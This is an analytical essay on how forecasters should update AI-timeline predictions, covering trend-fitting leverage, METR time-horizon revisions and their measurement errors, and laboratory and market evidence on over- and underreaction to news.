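Suppose a company has released ten models three months apart. The first nine lie exactly on a line with a doubling time of six months. The milestone is eight doublings above the line's present level, so the line reaches it in 48 months. The tenth model is twice as capable as the line predicted.

Refitting the line to all ten models shortens the doubling time to 5.4 months and moves the forecast arrival to about 41 months away. The line's higher starting level accounts for about two months of the change in arrival, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest. If the fifth model had been the surprise, the doubling time would have changed by only about two days.

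A forecaster who fits only the last four models gets a much larger change:

| | All models | Last four models |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage of the newest model | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Doubling time after the surprise | 5.4 months | 3.75 months |
| Arrival, counted from the tenth model | 41.4 months | 27.4 months |
| Arrival if the eleventh model is back on the old line | 43.4 months | 38.5 months |

The last row shows how unstable the short fit is. Adding one ordinary model moves its arrival date eleven months later, which reverses more than half of the update. The forecaster who used all the models moves the date only two months later.

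### METR's estimates since 2025

METR's original time horizon data, released in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019. METR already suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, but the evidence for the faster rate came from only six models. When a straight line is fitted to six evenly spaced points, the newest has a leverage of 0.52, meaning that the fitted value at that point shifts by 52% of any change in the point itself.

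In January, METR (2026) published version 1.1, with a larger set of tasks. The table gives the doubling times under both versions, with confidence intervals where METR reported them. The last column shows how long eight doublings would take at the newer rate.

| Models in the fit | Original version | Version 1.1 | Eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 4.3 years |
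| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 2.9 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.9 years |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row of version 1.1 uses the old horizons for those models. The choice of starting year changes the forecast by more than two years, far more than a single new model would change a forecast fitted to all the data.

The difference between the versions came mainly from changes to the tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The new set lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lowering the estimates for earlier models and raising one for a later model made the trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the two task sets have slightly different distributions of difficulty and so measure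 slightly different trends.

The new doubling time since 2023 falls inside the old confidence interval, but the change is more surprising than that suggests. METR explains that the interval describes how the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share most of their tasks.

The scale may also have made growth since 2024 look faster. On version 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Much of that increase was between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 113 days between the two.

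In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued to improve exponentially while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. In one such task, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such ratings show improvement but cannot be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks whose results are hard to check.

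### Measurement errors at the end of the line

The newest models have the most leverage and the least certain horizons. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the other 26. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones METR overestimated, which probably makes the best models' horizons too long. One rough correction would shorten them by 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

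The shape of the fitted curve also affects the horizon estimate. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Those few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and without them it could fall more steeply.

Excluding the publicly available tasks lowered the same model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. In the worked example, overstating the newest model's capability by that much would make the forecast arrival five months earlier in the ten-model fit and seventeen months earlier in the four-model fit.

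METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March. A penalty had made all the curves too shallow, which overstated the horizons of strong models and understated those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. Such an error makes the trend too steep even if each horizon stays well inside its confidence interval.

Long tasks become uninformative once models can do most of them. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which leaves only five to distinguish a better model. METR's February progress report (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated.

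### Errors that leave the doubling time alone

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor harms a forecast much less, because on a log scale it raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. This helps explain why the doubling time barely changed when ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The confidence intervals around individual horizons became 14% wider.

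ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that would move the date of reaching a fixed horizon by about five months.

METR leaves out failed human attempts, which may introduce a systematic error. When ErnestScribbler took them into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but agrees that treating a failed attempt of several hours as a sign that the task takes longer would increase the measured lengths. Correcting for overestimated long tasks would lower the horizons, so the true horizons could be longer or shorter than the published ones.

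A larger error can also have a limited effect on dates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an essay on the same data, argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Yet it estimates that this shifts timelines by no more than about a year. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about 14 months at 131 days each.

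An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data needed to check. If it had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's trend shows.

### The AI Futures Project's new doubling time

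In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland chose 4.5. The AI Futures Project cited the faster trend in version 1.1, new models that kept up the pace seen since 2024, and its own further analysis of the existing data.

The new version alone could explain most of the change. It shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The same proportional cut would reduce a 5.5-month doubling time to 4.4 months. This reduction is slightly larger than Lifland's revision and about three quarters of Kokotajlo's. Over eight doublings, Lifland's revision brings arrival forward by eight months and Kokotajlo's by a year.

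Neither of them adopted METR's fastest doubling time, which was 89 days, or just under three months, since 2024. They chose 4 and 4.5 months, on either side of the 131 days that METR found since 2023. They had three newly evaluated models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but revised their estimates much less than they would have if they had fitted only the latest releases.

Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC would require, from three years to one. At a constant four months per doubling, this alone would bring AC about six months closer. His first change concerned the speed of progress, while this one concerns the distance left. But both drew on Opus 4.6, and if he was impressed by its strong coding, they partly count the same evidence twice.

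With the other changes to the forecast, Lifland's median for AC moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, a shift about as large as Kokotajlo's. In August, Lifland and colleagues added methods based on revenue and programmers' speed-up, and were surprised that these gave similar dates to the time horizon method. Disagreement about whether each doubling of the horizon should take less computing power and research than the last can lead to vastly different dates, but it affects the speed-up method much less.

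### Noise, a jump or a faster trend

The simplest protection against a misleading new point is to fit the line without it and see how far the point falls from the line's prediction. Including the point in the fit moves the line towards it, so the point looks less surprising than it was. In the worked example, the tenth model is one doubling above the line through the first nine, but only 0.65 doublings above the line refitted to all ten.

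Whether that is a large miss depends on how far models usually fall from the trend line. Suppose the nine earlier models typically fell half a doubling from it. The prediction for the tenth would then have a standard error of about 0.62 doublings, because the line itself would also be uncertain. Even if the trend had not changed, the tenth model would miss the prediction by at least one doubling, in either direction, about 15% of the time.

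If the miss is too large to ignore, it still has several possible explanations, and they imply very different dates:

| Explanation of the tenth model | Capability of the eleventh, compared with the old line | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | As predicted | 48 months |
| A one-time jump | Twice as high | 42 months |
| Faster growth since the ninth model | Four times as high | 14 months |

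The ten-model fit's estimate of 41 months is close to the estimate for a one-time jump only by coincidence. The straight line assumes a constant growth rate and spreads the surprise over the whole period. A forecaster could instead give the three explanations probabilities of, say, 45%, 40% and 15%. The median would be 42 months, and the forecast would keep a 15% chance of arrival within 14 months, which a single fitted line doesn't show. The eleventh model would then help distinguish the explanations.

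With more data, a forecaster can compare one straight line with a broken line whose slope changes at some date. The broken line always fits at least as well because its slope can change, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the trend changed. In the example, a line that breaks at the ninth model passes exactly through the tenth, whatever its score. Choosing the break date after looking at the data makes it more likely that the test will detect a change that didn't happen. In large samples, the usual 5% threshold for the test statistic is about 3.8 if the date was fixed beforehand, but between 8 and 9 if the analyst searched most of the record for the best-fitting date.

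METR's chart of Anthropic's models shows how hard this comparison is. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) redrew the chart with different subsets of models and different lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well, which is a smaller acceleration than the 1.9 times in METR's main fit.

The number of independent points can also be smaller than it looks. Two of the internal models on that chart share release dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks each pair comes from different stages of the same training run. The scores within each pair differ by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If dprkay is right, counting both models in each pair gives those training runs double weight near the end of the line, where leverage is highest. Averaging each pair before fitting would fix this.

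### Choosing the window and the models

Fixing the fitting window in advance stops the newest result from influencing which older results count. Before a release, a forecaster can write down the measure, the first model to include and the rule for adding new ones. They can also calculate how far each plausible result would move the arrival date. If a result twice as high as expected would move the date by twenty months, the window is probably too short, which is easier to admit before the result is known.

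Fitting the trend over two windows is better than choosing the one that gives the more exciting answer. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. The adjustment was too small, but it let recent models affect the forecast without discarding the earlier ones. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time for 2025 came from a window of less than eight months, so a few models could determine it.

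A growth rate calculated from just two dates is even less reliable. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported coding speed-up from AI rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. But Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. After correcting for this, Lifland and colleagues got a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers. He put the current speed-up at 2x and the level needed for AC at 20x. With those values, AC would be about 8 months away if the doubling time is two months, 15 months away if it is 3.5 months, and 21 months away if it is 5 months.

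Selection also affects which models appear on the chart. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, points out that METR adds models when it thinks they are likely to push the frontier. Fithian notes that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so METR's curve-fitting method does not force them to lie on a straight line over time. The essay therefore goes too far when it argues that a steady doubling time follows almost automatically from that method.

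Selecting only record-setting models still biases the trend, because a record is more likely to come from a model whose score was too high by luck. Suppose two equally capable models come out in the same month, and the error in each measured horizon is typically half a doubling. The higher measurement will overstate their true horizon by about 22% on average. If every period had the same number of competing models, this would raise the whole line without changing its slope. But if more companies now compete for the record than in 2020, the overstatement grows with time and makes the line too steep.

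Missing measurements can have the opposite effect. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete list of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published horizon. If one of them would have set a record, the chart shows that record late or not at all. A forecaster can reduce both problems by fitting the trend to all the leading companies' main models, whether or not they set records, and by treating a missing measurement as unknown rather than as a sign that progress has stalled.

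### When recent models should count for more

Using all the data is a mistake if the process that produced it has changed. Suppose growth speeds up after the seventh model, from a doubling every six months to one every 3.75 months. The next three models are then 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9 times as capable as the old line predicted. A fit to all ten models gives a doubling time of 5.1 months and arrival in 38 months, but the correct answer is just under 27 months. Because the fit includes the older models, it misses almost three quarters of the acceleration, and the forecaster underreacts by almost a year. A fit to only the last four models would give the right date.

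A short window makes the estimated slope less certain. If models typically scatter around the line by half a doubling, the slope from four models is about four times as uncertain as the slope from ten, and a central estimate of 3.75 months for the doubling time would have a 95% range of about 2.4 to 8.3 months. Giving older models gradually less weight is often a sensible compromise, since it avoids a sudden cut-off that a forecaster could choose to suit the result.

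Evidence from outside the chart can justify a shorter window. Reasoning models gave developers a new way to improve performance in 2024, which is a reason to give less weight to earlier models. Lifland and colleagues summarise METR's finding that AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which is a reason to give still more weight to the latest models. But such a change can be temporary. A company can multiply its spending on a new training method many times while the method takes up little of its budget, and growth may slow once the method takes up most of it.

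The order of the surprises also matters. Fitting the last four models gives a doubling time of 3.75 months whether growth has sped up since the seventh model or only the tenth is above the line. In the first case, three models in a row have exceeded the old trend by growing margins. In the second, the estimate depends entirely on the tenth model, and if its score was a measurement error, the forecast is almost 21 months too early.

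## Laboratory experiments on overreaction and underreaction

To show that someone has moved a belief too far, a researcher has to know how far it should have moved. Nobody can calculate this for a new AI model, but the calculation is easy in a game of chance, and psychologists have used such games since the 1960s to study how people respond to evidence.

The classic experiment uses two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue chips and the other with 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter chooses a bag at random, draws twelve chips with replacement, and gets eight red and four blue. Subjects then estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag. Typical answers lie between 70% and 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of that bag, and each blue chip cancels one red, so the four extra reds have a combined ratio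 of about 30.

The psychologist Ward Edwards called this pattern conservatism. In his 1968 essay *Conservatism in human information processing*, he reported that people change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires, but by too little. Someone who answers 75% treats a likelihood ratio of 30 as if it were 3. Edwards thought people understand what a single chip means but are bad at combining the evidence from many chips.

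*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reported three earlier experiments in which conservatism decreased when each piece of data was less informative. Conservatism did not depend on the prior probabilities and stayed constant as the amount of data grew.

### The strength and weight of evidence

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) proposes that people both overreact and underreact because they pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, and too little to its weight, meaning how reliable it is.

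Suppose a coin is biased so that one side comes up 60% of the time, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. Three heads in three tosses and 18 heads in 33 tosses are equally good evidence that the coin favours heads. In both cases there are three more heads than tails, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 77%. But 100% heads looks much more convincing than 55%. People who judge by the percentage will tend to overreact to the short run and underreact to the long one.

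Both kinds of evidence exist for AI timelines. METR's published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was extreme but very uncertain. The trend since 2019 consists of many modest improvements and is far more reliable than any one of them.

### Weak and strong signals

Most early experiments tested only fairly informative evidence. Augenblick and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 21 papers. In every surveyed experiment where people saw a single signal of the standard kind, the signal pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, published in 2025, tests a much wider range of signal strengths.

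In the main experiment, 500 people recruited online saw one card, which was equally likely to come from a green or a purple deck. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the reverse proportions. If 60% of one deck were diamonds and 60% of the other were spades, the card's suit would indicate the right deck 60% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Participants stated the probability that the card came from each deck, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a large bonus.

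Participants overreacted to signals that were right less than 60% of the time and underreacted to those that were right at least two thirds of the time (a likelihood ratio of 2 or more). The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at an estimated accuracy of 64%, or a ratio of about 1.8. On the logarithmic scale, participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest, with ratios near 20, as about two thirds of their actual strength.

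A simple curve fits the average response well:

perceived log ratio = 0.88 × (true log ratio)^0.76

The table applies it to a forecaster who starts at 30%.

| True likelihood ratio | Perceived ratio | Correct new probability | Probability the curve predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 32% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 39% | 40% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 46% | 45% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 63% | 57% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 81% | 69% |
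| 20 | 7.6 | 90% | 76% |

A single overreaction to weak evidence produces an error of about one percentage point here, while underreaction to very strong evidence produces an error of more than ten. But weak evidence arrives more often. Ten independent signals in the same direction, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, should raise the forecast from 30% to 53%. Overreacting to each of them as the curve predicts would raise it to 65%, and counting overlapping signals as independent would raise it further.

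Augenblick and colleagues propose that people usually know which way a piece of news should shift their beliefs but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. It is sensible to adjust a rough estimate towards the strength that news usually has, which raises the estimates for weak signals and lowers them for strong ones. Someone with no idea of a signal's strength would respond equally strongly to all news.

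As the theory predicts, the pattern was stronger among people whose answers were more erratic and among those who did worse on a short reasoning test. It also weakened with practice over the twelve rounds. A follow-up with another 500 participants set the starting probability at one quarter, one third or one half, and found the same switch from overreaction to underreaction.

Two further tasks in the original experiment resemble problems that AI forecasters face. In one, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before guessing. Most bought at least one even when the cards were too unreliable to be worth the price. When each card was right 73% of the time and buying three was best, 81% bought fewer. In the other task, participants knew only that the card was equally likely to be almost useless or to be right about 80% of the time. The correct answer was about 66%, but the average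 answer was only 61% or 62%. Readers of METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic also had to judge evidence without knowing how reliable it was.

### Basketball, betting and options

Updating beliefs about card decks is somewhat like taking a mathematics exam. In a more natural test, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after a made or missed shot, then compared their answers with a calculator's estimates based on past games. Early in a game, a basket is weak evidence of who will win, but near the end it can be strong evidence. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it, switching from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter.

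The fans switched from overreaction to underreaction at a likelihood ratio of about 1.24, compared with 1.8 for the card players. Evidence with a ratio of 1.5 would therefore produce slight overreaction with cards and clear underreaction with basketball. This fits the theory if people adjust towards whatever strength they consider typical, and single baskets are mostly weak evidence. Nobody can therefore apply the thresholds of 1.5 and 2 to AI news without knowing how much forecasters expect a typical piece of news to matter.

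Betting and financial markets, where real money is at stake, show a similar pattern. The correct probabilities in these markets are unknown, so Augenblick and colleagues used the rule that belief movement should on average equal the reduction in uncertainty. Their betting data covered about 260,000 matches in five sports. Relative to the reduction in uncertainty, the odds moved too much early in a match and usually too little near the end. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, as it did among the fans.

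The early excess was small. With each match divided into 24 periods, the excess per period was about what would result if the implied probability rose by three percentage points and then fell back without anyone learning anything.

The options data covered 955 expiry dates between 1996 and 2018. The prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, can be used to calculate the probability traders appear to give each range of future index values. Months before expiry, a day's news removed almost no uncertainty about the final value, yet the probabilities kept moving back and forth. Movement fell below the reduction in uncertainty only in roughly the last ten trading days, and the probabilities moved too much over the whole life of a contract.

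These market results are weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments are. A price reflects many traders' beliefs, and speculative trading can make it react more strongly than those beliefs do. Other errors, such as neglecting prior probabilities, can also produce excess movement. But the pattern appeared even though participants in these markets had strong reasons to be accurate, so it doesn't occur only when inexperienced people are asked about decks of cards.

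### Inferring a state and forecasting an outcome

The wording of the question can change the direction of the error even when the evidence stays the same. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told participants about a firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with random variation. After seeing one month's growth, participants estimated the probability that the firm was good. In a separate part of the experiment, they saw the same information and forecast the next month's growth.

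The two questions have the same numerical answer. If the firm has a 55% chance of being good, its expected growth is 55% of 100, which is 55. Yet when participants estimated the chance that the firm was good, 61% of their answers were underreactions and 24% were overreactions. When they forecast its growth, 40% were underreactions and 53% were overreactions.

Much of the gap came from two shortcuts. Suppose the starting odds are even, growth varies with a standard deviation of 100, and the firm grows by 70 in the first month. The likelihood ratio in favour of a good firm is then only 1.22, so the correct forecast is 55. In 12% of the forecasts, participants repeated the growth they had just seen, which would be 70 here. In another 21%, they answered as if the firm were certain to be the type that better matched the signal, which would give 100. When participants judged the firm's type, both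 shortcuts were rare, and the most common response was to leave the probability unchanged.

Reminding participants of their own probabilities while they forecast growth hardly reduced the gap, so the errors probably did not come from difficulty with the arithmetic. The gap disappeared when the researchers reworded the forecasting question so that its answer looked less like the signal.

AI forecasters also have to answer both kinds of question. They infer a hidden state when they judge whether progress has sped up, and they predict a future outcome when they estimate when AC will arrive. Someone who takes the latest doubling time as the future rate makes the first mistake in the experiment, and someone who picks the scenario that best fits the latest model and ignores the others makes the second. A forecaster who makes either mistake could still be too slow to accept that growth has changed.

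The experiment does not settle which error is more likely in AI timeline forecasts. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly find overreaction. Overreaction is more common for distant horizons and for changes that soon fade, while underreaction is more common for near horizons and lasting changes. AI timeline forecasts often look many years ahead, which suggests overreaction, but gains in AI capability rarely reverse, which suggests underreaction.

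### Many possible answers and surprising news

Most of these experiments offered only two possible states, while an arrival distribution covers dozens of dates, and this difference may matter a great deal. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, first repeated the bag experiment with two bags and found the usual underreaction. When they added a third bag, most participants overreacted, whether the signal was precise or noisy. The overreaction grew as the number of bags increased, up to eleven.

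One of their examples shows why. It has five equally likely types of asset, with chances of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of rising in price. If the price rises, the probability that the asset is the best type should increase only from 20% to 28%, because the middle types could easily have produced the same result. But people can't keep all five types in mind, so they concentrate on the one that fits the news best and give it too much probability. With two types, this distortion is smaller, and people underreact overall because they have difficulty processing the signal.

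A striking success fits the earliest arrival dates best, and a disappointing model fits the latest ones. In both cases, forecasters may pay too little attention to the dates in between. They can reduce this risk by estimating how likely the result would be if the true arrival date fell in each range, including the ranges that come to mind least readily.

Ba and colleagues also found that overreaction increased as signals became noisier, as in the card experiment. When one state started out much more likely than the other, participants overreacted to news that contradicted their expectations and underreacted to news that confirmed them. This complicates the claim that people underreact to strong evidence, because the most important news is often surprising.

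*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a more general model that allows for such conflicts. In this model, the proper response to a signal depends on several features of the situation. People who neglect one feature overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but neglecting several at once can break that pattern.

### Detecting a change in the trend

Forecasters who follow AI progress also have to decide whether an unusual result means that the trend itself has changed. Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005) reports three experiments in which participants watched a series of signals and judged whether the process behind them had changed. Participants underreacted most when changes were common and signals were precise, and overreacted most when changes were rare and signals were noisy.

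Massey and Wu call the cause system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the signal in front of them and pay too little attention to the system that produced it. For example, if there is a 2% chance that a trend has changed and a new result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a change, the probability rises only to 3%. If the initial chance is 20% and the ratio is 9, it rises to 69%. Someone who finds both results equally impressive and answers 30% each time will overreact badly in the first case and underreact badly in the second.

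*Demand Forecasting Behavior*, a laboratory study of time-series forecasting, also found that people overreacted to their forecast errors when the series was relatively stable and underreacted when it was unstable. These mistakes harmed forecasts more in the stable series.

Whether AI progress counts as stable depends partly on how often a forecaster checks it. METR's findings point to two accelerations since 2019, or about one every three and a half years. If there are ten major releases a year, the chance of a new change at any given release is about 3%, and one release is a noisy signal, which makes overreaction more likely. Over a full year, a change is much more likely and ten releases together are much more informative, which makes underreaction more likely. A forecaster could therefore overreact to each new model and still be too slow to accept that the trend had changed.

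### What the experiments predict for AI news

The card and basketball experiments suggest that forecasters will move too much on routine releases, which carry little information, and too little on rare results that are close to decisive. The other experiments support only part of this prediction:

| AI news | Weak and strong signals | Strength and weight | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A striking but unreliable result | Too much movement | Too much | Too much |
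| A long run of on-trend releases | Too much on each | Too little on the whole run | Too little |
| A rare, decisive and unexpected result | Too little | Unclear | Too much |

The prediction is most likely to hold for a striking but unreliable result, such as an impressive demonstration or a record on a few tasks. For a long run of on-trend releases, it depends largely on whether the forecaster updates after each one or considers them together. Augenblick and colleagues confirmed Griffin and Tversky's earlier finding that people react less to several signals seen at once than to a single signal of the same total strength. A forecaster who reviews a year of releases in one sitting may therefore update too little, even though updating after each release would have led to too large a change.

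The experiments disagree on how people react to decisive news. METR's November assessment was informative and, for many people, surprising. People would be expected to underreact to it because it was strong evidence, but to overreact because it was surprising and there were many possible arrival dates. The experiments therefore don't clearly support either Tadepalli's view that people updated too quickly or the view that they were still updating too slowly.

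### Whether the results transfer to AI timelines

Augenblick and colleagues set out four conditions for their theory, each of which can fail for AI news. People have to pay attention to the news, know which way it points, form a reasonable estimate of its strength, and realise that this estimate is imprecise.

Participants in an experiment have to respond to every card, but a forecaster can ignore a minor release. A forecaster who does so underreacts to weak evidence, whereas the theory predicts overreaction. Forecasters may notice only the releases that get wide coverage and overreact to those, while missing smaller improvements that would have been more informative.

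The direction of AI news is often unclear as well. An on-trend release can justifiably lower one forecaster's probability of arrival by 2030 and raise another's. In the card experiment, by contrast, a diamond plainly favoured the deck with more diamonds, so almost all participants moved in the right direction. The theory predicts that people who don't know which way a signal points will stay close to their previous belief. Forecasters may therefore respond too little to an ambiguous release, however informative it is.

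A whole group can also misjudge the strength of evidence in the same direction. Basketball fans drew on different experiences, so their errors partly cancelled out, but AI forecasters often read the same headline score from the same launch announcement. If that score overstates what the model can do, the whole group may overreact, even if the true evidence is fairly strong.

The fourth condition probably holds for careful forecasters, at least some of the time. The AI Futures Project, for example, did not simply adopt the date from its filtered model. A forecaster who trusted such a calculation completely would have no reason to adjust it towards a more typical update, and the forecast would contain any error in it.

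Distance from resolution is another imperfect guide. The options results suggest that people overreact to news about distant events, but AI milestones have no scheduled date, whereas option traders know the expiry date and when news will become more informative. A discovery today could provide decisive evidence about whether a milestone will arrive in the 2030s, or a milestone could be a few months away without anyone knowing it.

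The greatest obstacle is that AI events have no known likelihoods. The card experiment provided them, and the basketball study could estimate them from many past games. Nobody has a record of how often a result like METR's appears one year before a milestone compared with twenty years before. METR's finding was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model, while Mowshowitz had expected something like it, so they would disagree about the correct update even if both followed Bayes' rule perfectly.

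Forecasters can check whether their updates match their own judgements of the evidence. Suppose someone at 30% says that a new release has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of early arrival and then moves to 40%. That move implies a ratio of 1.56, so either the stated ratio was too low or the update was too large. Writing the ratio down before changing the forecast reveals the inconsistency, although it can't show which number is wrong.

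## Scored forecasts and repeated expert surveys

Once a forecasting tournament's questions are resolved, researchers can see which updating habits the accurate forecasters had. They still can't tell how large each update should have been, because nobody knows the correct probability for a real event at a given moment. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied these habits in *Small steps to accuracy*, using four years of data from the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015.

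They analysed 515 people who had each updated on at least ten questions. The 481 questions were mostly about world politics, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date, and the median question stayed open for 81 days. For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster's score each day was

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 and the worst possible forecast scores 2.

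Atanasov and colleagues measured each person's updating habits on a random half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half, so a few lucky questions could not produce the link by themselves. They then divided people at the median size and frequency of their updates:

| Updates | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.39 |
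| Large and infrequent | 0.43 |

The people who made small, frequent updates did about half a standard deviation better than average, and those who made large, infrequent updates did about half a standard deviation worse.

The mean update was 20 percentage points overall and 11 points for superforecasters, the project's title for its top 2% each season. But superforecasters made about five forecasts per question, while the average person made only two, an initial forecast and one revision. Four revisions of 11 points add up to 44 points of movement, more than twice the average person's 20.

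### Why small steps may not cause accuracy

Forecasters who made smaller updates started out more accurate. Those whose updates were one standard deviation smaller had first forecasts that were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, but their last forecasts were only 0.04 standard deviations more accurate. How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones. This suggests that small updates are mostly a sign of a good starting point, while frequent updating helps a forecast improve.

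Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts with larger or smaller updates. Making all updates 20–30% larger improved the final scores by only 0.3% on average, and making them smaller worsened the scores by up to 4%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. So most people underreacted slightly, as in the laboratory experiments on conservatism.

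The movement test produced a different result on the same data. On average, the forecasts moved more than their initial uncertainty justified, by 0.074 for large updaters and 0.006 for small ones. A bad starting forecast can explain both results. If someone says 10% when the evidence supports 40%, correcting the mistake adds 0.09 to their movement, and a consistent forecaster at 40% should expect another 0.24 before the question is settled. The total of 0.33 is far above the 0.09 justified by a starting forecast of 10%, even though every update was correct.

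A training experiment provides some evidence that smaller updates help. The project randomly assigned about half of its forecasters to an hour of training. The training improved accuracy by 8–10% and made updates 12% smaller. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates account for 29% of the improvement in accuracy, with a 95% interval of 9–55%. But the training also taught people to start from historical base rates, which could have improved their first forecasts and left them with less to correct. The researchers warn that simply advising people to make small updates would not make them more accurate.

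They also caution that the results may not apply where large shifts are common. Of the questions with a clear status quo, 77% ended with no change. On questions that ended in a change or did not depend on timing, the link between small updates and accuracy was about a third as strong and no longer statistically significant. AI progress questions often end in a change, so a forecaster who moves a timeline by several years may have good reason to do so, though such a large move may also mean the earlier date was unsound.

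### AI forecasts that have come due

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred:

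| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

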